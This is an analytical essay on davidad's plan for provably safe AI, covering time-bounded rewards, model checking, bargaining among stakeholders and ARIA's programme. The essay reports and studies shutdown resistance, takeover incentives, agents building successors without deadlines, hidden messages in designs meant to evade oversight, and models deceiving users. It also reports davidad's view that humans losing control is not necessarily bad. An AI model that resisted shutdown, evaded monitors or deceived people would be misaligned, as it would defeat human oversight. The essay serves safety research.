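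The competition's results also support davidad's demand for a separate trusted checker. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that Ladner and colleagues counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample, including the winner, which gave one. The organisers do not yet require a checkable proof whenever a tool reports that a property holds, but they hope to eventually. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a property proved by a very small margin may not hold when the network runs.

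AI has already made verifiers easier to build. Two developers built Vibecheck, the tool in second place, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It solved 3,108 problems. There is less evidence on using AI heuristics inside the search. Kolly and Segerie proposed recording the choices of an existing model checker, training a language model to imitate them, and then rewarding it for solving problems quickly. About two years later, one of the two reported that the planned work on heuristics had not been done.

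### What computer-checked mathematics adds

The best evidence for AI-guided proof search comes from mathematics. AI systems now write long proofs in a formal language, and a program checks every step.

The length of a safety proof is therefore a weaker objection than it was in 2022. This division of labour is also what davidad wants, because nobody has to trust the system that wrote the proof.

An AI system formalising a known theorem can follow a proof that mathematicians have already written, but a safety claim about a new policy has no such proof and may be false. Mathematicians also organise their proofs around concepts that make each part manageable, and a trained network may have no similar structure. AI agents may therefore find it easier to prove safety for policies that developers have deliberately built from separate parts, each with its own guarantee. Even then, the theorem would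 describe the physical world only as well as the world model does.

### A deadline built into the reward

The Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis is that people can put a time limit on reinforcement learning so that high-performing agents avoid lock-in. davidad is "pretty confident of this", more than he is of the other three hypotheses.

An agent may resist being switched off because it can earn no more reward afterwards. If its future has no end, even a tiny chance of shutdown puts an enormous amount of reward at risk, and taking over the world to prevent shutdown can look worthwhile. davidad worked out a reward scheme that removes this incentive. Suppose a task lasts T steps and the reward at each step lies between r and R. After the last step, the agent receives nothing more if it has shut down. If it is still running, it receives a penalty of C × T × (R − r), where C is greater than 1.

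An agent that shuts down with probability p can then expect at most

T × R − (1 − p) × C × T × (R − r)

An agent that is certain to shut down receives at least T × r. An agent that shuts down with probability p can do as well only if (1 − p) × C is at most 1. So if some policy can shut down with certainty, the best policy must shut down with a probability of at least 1 − 1/C, which is 99.9% when C = 1,000.

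This is a shutdown timer rather than a shutdown button. With a button, people decide when to stop the agent, which gives it a reason to influence their decision. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to make an agent indifferent to such a button and reportedly gave up. A timer avoids this problem because the deadline arrives whatever the agent does, but the agent still has a reason to resist being stopped early. davidad's example is a robot with ten minutes to fold laundry. A plan to take over the world would be useless to it if the plan took a day. But if the robot could secure itself against interference in two minutes, doing so might be worth the time if it thought the chance of an early shutdown was above 20%.

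Kolly and Segerie think the timer lets the plan bypass the problem of corrigibility, which is how to build an AI that accepts correction. This claim is too strong, because people may need to correct the system before its time is up. The proof also covers only the best possible policy, and training may produce a network that pursues something else in unfamiliar situations. The model checker would therefore also have to prove that the system shuts down on time and accepts being shut down early.

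### What people would deploy

The top-level policy works with an abstract picture of the world, which keeps the computation manageable. It delegates tasks that need detailed perception, such as writing a program, controlling a robot or talking to a patient, to narrow, short-lived policies and defines the reward for each. Kolly and Segerie would train these task policies in higher-resolution simulations of small parts of the world model. They would also confine each policy to a particular place and role, and might require several policies to agree before acting, as aircraft use triple-redundant computers.

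Separate modules estimate the state of the world from sensor data. davidad wants to combine the estimates from a large ensemble of them into a credal set, so that a few faulty or dishonest modules cannot easily mislead the policy.

The task policies are a weak point. The top-level policy would create them after people had approved it, but neither description gives them their own certificates. Either the top-level policy's proof has to cover everything the task policies might do, or the checker has to run again for each new task policy. For a policy that talks to patients, the first option would mean proving limits on persuasion in advance.

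The sources also differ on how long the top-level policy should run. In davidad's post, the founding coalition might allow it some number of decades, weighing the harm of lock-in during that time against how long a fuller solution to alignment would take. Kolly and Segerie give the example of a week for the top-level policy and a minute for the task policies. In a comment elsewhere, davidad suggested running the top-level policy for days, after which human operators would decide whether to deploy it again.

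Shorter terms make the system safer by letting people compare events with the model's predictions between runs, correct the model and demand a new proof. Without these checks, ten runs of ten steps in the invented example carry the same 26% risk as one run of a hundred. A term of decades removes most of this benefit.

### Harm that outlasts the deadline

An agent that does not care what happens after its deadline has no reason to entrench itself permanently, but also none to leave the world in good order. One commenter imagined an AI that builds a skyscraper which collapses as soon as the AI's deadline passes. Others pointed out that nothing in the reward stops an agent from creating a successor without a deadline, and the agent might even gain by doing so. For example, a laundry-folding robot could build a long-lived AI that seizes resources, and promise some of them to anyone who helps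 with the folding now. davidad accepted this objection and said that his scheme does nothing to counter such trades.

Another commenter suggested that an agent unsure whether it had really shut down would try to control later events to make sure it had. davidad replied that if the penalty is not too large, the slight gain in certainty would not be worth the effort of building a successor. The commenter was not persuaded, because an agent with half a day left after finishing its task may pursue even very small gains.

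davidad also concedes that the timer cannot be applied directly to saving the world. Any agent with enough time and power to save the world would also have enough to take control of it, and would probably find this useful. The deadline therefore does little to protect people from the top-level policy, which needs exactly that much power. It is much more useful for the task policies, which can do less in a minute. To prevent lock-in by the top-level policy, the specification would have to cover the state in which it leaves the world, including any successors, and the world model would have to extend well beyond the deadline.

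### A flop or a catastrophe

davidad's claim that a false hypothesis would lead to "a flop rather than a catastrophe" is largely true of model checking, because everyone can see when a search has produced no certificate. The danger is that people under pressure from a competitor will respond by weakening the specification or narrowing the credal sets until a proof appears. A rule that fixes both before the search begins, and requires a fresh review of any later change, would make this harder.

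A mistake in the world model can go unnoticed. If the modellers in the invented example overlooked a danger that raises the true chance of harm to 1.3% per step, the real risk over 100 steps would be about 73%. The certificate would still give 26%, and the checker would still accept it, because the proof is correct for the model it refers to. More computing power or a better checker would not reveal the error. Reviewers might find it before deployment, but if they do not, the first sign will be an event to which the model assigned a very low probability. People might have time to act on that sign if the term is a week, but with a term of decades they would have to stop a system that may have reasons to keep running.

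## Who would have to adopt it, and what became of it

Several policies may pass the same certification check and suit different countries or companies, so the plan needs a way to choose which one to deploy. It also needs to give rivals a reason to take part, because those who stay outside could build a dangerous system first.

### How the parties would choose

In davidad's description, the negotiation starts before any policy exists, with an agenda-setting system that helps the human representatives agree on which principles and outcomes are open to bargaining. The learning algorithm then trains policies under many weightings of the stakeholders' requirements. A bargaining solver calculates how much each stakeholder would value each policy and selects a Pareto-optimal bargain, meaning one that can't be improved for one party without making it worse for another.

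Many bargains usually meet that condition, so the solver needs a further rule, which davidad leaves open. The best-known candidate, from the mathematician John Nash, maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. Suppose policy P is worth 10 to country A and 1 to country B, policy Q is worth 1 to A and 10 to B, and a cautious policy R is worth 4 to each. If both countries get nothing without a deal, Nash's rule selects a fair coin toss between P and Q, which is worth 5.5 to each on average, more than R. Because a bargain can depend on chance in this way, davidad wants the solver to draw its random numbers from a public source that anyone can verify, so that neither side can rig the result.

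Now suppose A is ahead in AI and could expect 4 without a deal. The same rule gives P a 72% chance, and the bargain is worth 7.5 to A and 3.5 to B. A party with a better fallback gets a better bargain, so a solver of this kind does not even out differences in power.

The stakeholders would then review the chosen policy and vote on whether to deploy it. davidad suggests deciding by weighted majority, or by any other procedure that a weighted majority prefers. Because the solver works with estimates of what people value, the vote gives stakeholders a chance to reject a bargain that those estimates wrongly favored. However, a majority could also deploy a policy over the objections of a minority whose interests the solver had misjudged.

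### Why rivals might join

davidad's case for the coalition appears in the annex to Kolly and Segerie's explanation. Decision-makers will join a shared project more readily, he argues, if they can see how it would govern the result and why that would be better for everyone than the status quo. Regulation would also be easier to defend if it stood for fairness and public benefit as well as safety. And since he expected different labs to be good at different components, many companies and countries could each contribute a part, as they did with the International Space Station.

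The argument depends on decision-makers believing that even the winner of a race would face a real chance of catastrophe. davidad was more optimistic than some that this belief was already widespread.

The less dangerous labs think a race would be, the larger the share of the benefits they will want for joining the coalition. Suppose that two leading labs each have a 50% chance of winning a race, that the loser gets nothing, and that the coalition's own system carries a 5% risk of catastrophe. If a race carries a 40% risk, a lab gains by joining as long as it gets more than about 32% of the benefits. Giving both labs that share leaves over a third for everybody else. If a race carries only a 5% risk, each lab will want half, and nothing is left for anyone else. Risk-averse labs would settle for somewhat less, but they would still want more as the perceived danger fell.

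Kolly and Segerie raise a difficulty that no solver can remove. Somebody has to decide who speaks for each stakeholder and how much weight each receives, and that decision settles much of the outcome. The stakeholders might be countries, companies, religions or generations, including people not yet born. davidad mentions citizens' assemblies and elected representatives, and accepts that anyone who proposes to impose the architecture must also say who gets the bargaining power.

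Kolly and Segerie expected that the plan would also require the major labs to stop building larger models for at least a year, and for longer if the simulation needed a lot of computing power. The reviewer who rejected davidad's cost estimate doubted that governments and companies would accept this delay even if all the technical parts worked.

The coalition would also have to hold together when a member could gain most by leaving it. The AI modellers would have to be near the level of AGI, which Kolly and Segerie place above the ability to write papers for a leading machine-learning conference. They think AI with that ability could begin to improve itself. They thought OpenAI's plan at the time, to have AI systems do the alignment research, might be more realistic because it needed less capable models.

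### The roadmap of April 2023

davidad's roadmap, which he described as the fastest plausible course, had four stages. About two years later, Segerie compared it with what had happened.

| Stage | Planned date | Aim | Segerie's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | Third quarter of 2023 | Modelling theory, AI heuristics for the checker, small demonstrations | Mostly not done, with the theory in progress |
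| Industry projects | Fourth quarter of 2023 | First projects inside AI companies | No longer meaningful because of ARIA's programme |
| Laboratory commitments | Late 2024 or 2025, and by 2028 at the latest | A formal arrangement among labs to invest more in the architecture | Almost reached |
| International consortium | 2029, with talks from 2024 | Building the architecture | Coordination a bigger obstacle than expected |

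Davidad considered the third stage of the roadmap the critical one. To reach it, he wanted a public position paper with famous signatories, introductions to the labs' chief executives and a worked-out bargaining mechanism. He chose the consortium's date partly so that the project would not feel like a slowdown to people who favour faster AI.

Segerie found the coalition-building on track and the technical work behind schedule. The verdict on the third stage is generous, because it rests on davidad's public funding and a paper with well-known co-authors, neither of which is a commitment by an AI company to spend more on the architecture. By then, davidad had won support from researchers and one government agency. Segerie still considered the architecture the only plan that could end the acute risk period with a very powerful AI in a somewhat democratic way, but thought it would probably not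 happen in time.

### From one protective system to a set of tools

Davidad wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others. It describes a family of approaches with three components: a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that an AI system meets the specification relative to the model. These correspond to the first three hypotheses of the 2022 plan. The framework does not include a bargaining solver, a deadline or a single system that protects the world, so a researcher could accept it without accepting davidad's way of ending the acute risk period.

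By then davidad himself had moved on from the draft. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) had set out the combination of scientific world models and proofs as a research area for ARIA. In March 2024 he added a note to the original post saying that his thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme had made it largely outdated. The programme has £59 million and runs until the end of 2027. Its first thesis kept a political aim close to the draft's. According to ARIA, the programme would show that AI can do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so help build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verifiable "gatekeeper".

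Progress in AI changed this plan. The programme had set aside £18 million for a team to train AI systems that could use its tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explains that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now expected many of the abilities he had meant to fund to arrive soon anyway, and thought that he would more likely than not have selected no team. ARIA cancelled the selection in November and moved the money to the tools.

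The second change did more damage to the original idea. ARIA also cancelled a planned round of projects in areas such as energy and supply chains, which were meant to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA explains that rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A safer way of deploying AI protects people from misuse only if the dangerous way is unavailable. So the progress that helps the technical half of davidad's plan, by making proofs easier to produce with AI, also weakens its political half.

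In the May 2026 thesis, the new director, Nora Ammann, calls a timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely and aims instead to make society more resilient. The programme is building open-source tools that fleets of AI agents can use to write and check proofs, starting with cybersecurity. A funding call that closed on 1 July sought teams to build and verify security-critical components, and other teams to attack them.

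ARIA has kept one part of the 2022 plan almost unchanged. It still wants research on how groups with different attitudes to risk can agree on a specification, including formal bargaining solutions for cases where their preferences are only partly known. In August ARIA moved the programme into a broader research area called Trust Everything, Everywhere, where ARIA's *Funded projects* lists it beside another programme, Scaling Trust.

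davidad had handed over to Ammann by the end of April 2026. The Cognitive Revolution calls this a departure, but ARIA lists him as the programme's technical adviser. The handover alone is weak evidence that he had lost faith, because ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) gives three years as the usual term for a director and he had served almost that long. His own statements are much better evidence.

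### Why davidad gave up on coordination

In the July 2026 interview, davidad said that all his work from 2022 to 2025 had rested on the premise that once a safe method existed, international coordination would ensure that everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous used it or an equivalent. He no longer considers this attainable. The approach is also late, because it would have to be ready now to prevent the deployment of extremely dangerous AI, and in 2022 he had estimated that it would take five to ten years.

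He gives two reasons for the political change. One is a Chinese project, which Reuters reported on at the end of 2025, to end the country's dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines are needed to make the most advanced chips. Even if the project later fails, it is enough to spoil an agreement if China's leaders have grounds to expect success, presumably because they then have less reason to accept limits from countries that control the supply.

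His other reason is that leaders fear their own AI less than they did. He says coordination would be easy if everybody believed that the risk of catastrophe was 50% or more, but each side now sees a greater danger in a rival secretly breaking the agreement. This is the case in the calculation above where a race seems to carry only a 5% risk. davidad allows that a serious warning event clearly different from misuse could change people's minds again.

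He still thinks a deal between the United States and China against misuse is feasible. Under it, both countries would stop publishing the weights of their most advanced models and offer the models only behind filters that block catastrophic uses. They could go on competing, and the deal should be easier to police, since anyone can see a published model but a state can hide a data centre under a mountain.

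### What he still thinks is feasible

davidad has not changed his mind about the technical approach for narrow uses, where people can reliably audit the description of what counts as a hazard. People would keep a superintelligent system in a secure container and give it only problems with a single correct answer. In his example, the task is to design a protective mask of a given cost, weight and efficiency. Many designs would meet those requirements, and the system could use its freedom of choice to hide a message in one of them. People would therefore add a ranked list of perhaps fifty tiebreakers, such as the smoothest shape, until the system could prove that only one best design remained.

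His rough personal guess is that tasks of this kind generate 5 to 12% of GDP. A unique answer can still be harmful if the specification or the world model is wrong. More importantly, a contained system that designs masks does not stop others from building an uncontained one. The narrow version keeps the 2022 plan's safety method but gives up its purpose, unless the contained system's products are strong enough to defend the world.

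### The case that models are becoming good

davidad now expects the defence to come from AI systems with good values. He thinks that rogue AI is coming too, but that good systems will be numerous and will cooperate more easily, especially if they can prove things to one another. The proof tools from his old programme would then serve a coalition of AIs, where in 2022 they were to serve a coalition of people.

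His reasons begin with how models learn. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, mastered board games without any human examples, and davidad concluded from this that strategic ability could develop without any moral sense. In *Dialogue*, a January 2026 exchange with Gabriel Alfour, he says he still believes this is possible, but he thinks the most efficient way to gain strategic ability in practice is to learn nearly all human concepts, including the concept of good, and correct them.

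He also cites experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and found that it began to praise Hitler. He takes this to show that models represent good and evil along a single direction, so training in one virtue should strengthen others. Training a model only to pass tests has the opposite effect, because deception is one way to pass. He thinks this made OpenAI's o3 lie habitually, and that companies have since learned from it because misaligned products sell badly.

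In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, Vals and davidad connect this to the goal of the 2022 plan. davidad expects the present course of AI development, including self-improvement, to lead to systems that could end the acute risk period in a broadly acceptable way. He does not claim that 2026 models could oversee a pivotal process without mistakes. At that time he put the remaining risk at 5 to 8% and called it unacceptable. By July his estimate was below 5%.

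Alfour disputes the starting point because he believes that neither humans nor language models have discovered a general concept of the good, and that moral judgement fails badly outside familiar situations. He says that models give contradictory answers to moral questions depending on the prompt, and that they regularly lie to him. davidad concedes that models still often try to deceive their users. He compares them to a student who understands calculus but makes mistakes in an exam, and partly blames the hostile instructions that companies put into their prompts. The comparison is less convincing because lies, unlike random mistakes, usually serve a purpose.

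They also disagree about what counts as evidence. davidad regained his confidence largely by talking with the models, and he says existing benchmarks are poor measures of the quality he has in mind. Alfour answers that long conversations change people, however intelligent they are, and that he had expected this outcome. Some readers on the forum LessWrong worried that the models had simply persuaded davidad. One doubted that anyone could have enough evidence that today's good behaviour would survive a change in how developers build AI. davidad grants that his earlier self would have been very suspicious, and he told The Cognitive Revolution that he cannot pass his evidence on to others.

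The quasi-worst-case assumption of 2022 would have ruled out this evidence, because a model with good values and one that has learned what thoughtful people like to hear may give the same answers in every conversation.

His plan to contain the remaining failures has a similar weakness. If 20 AIs work together and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of defecting on a given day, he argues, a majority will never defect. That holds if their failures are independent, since the chance that 11 or more defect on the same day is then about 2 in 10²⁸. But if all 20 share a flaw from their training, the chance could be as high as one in a thousand each day, or about 31% over a year. davidad thinks different system prompts would probably provide enough variety and different model weights would add further protection. Nobody has shown that these measures make failures independent when every developer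 trains on much the same human writing.

davidad's current views also conflict with his old test for a good strategy, which judged improvements by people's actual preferences. He now thinks it is a mistake to aim to keep the long-term future under recognisably human control, and he considers it inevitable, and not necessarily bad, that biological humans will gradually lose power. Many of the stakeholders the 2022 plan would have included would probably vote against such a future.
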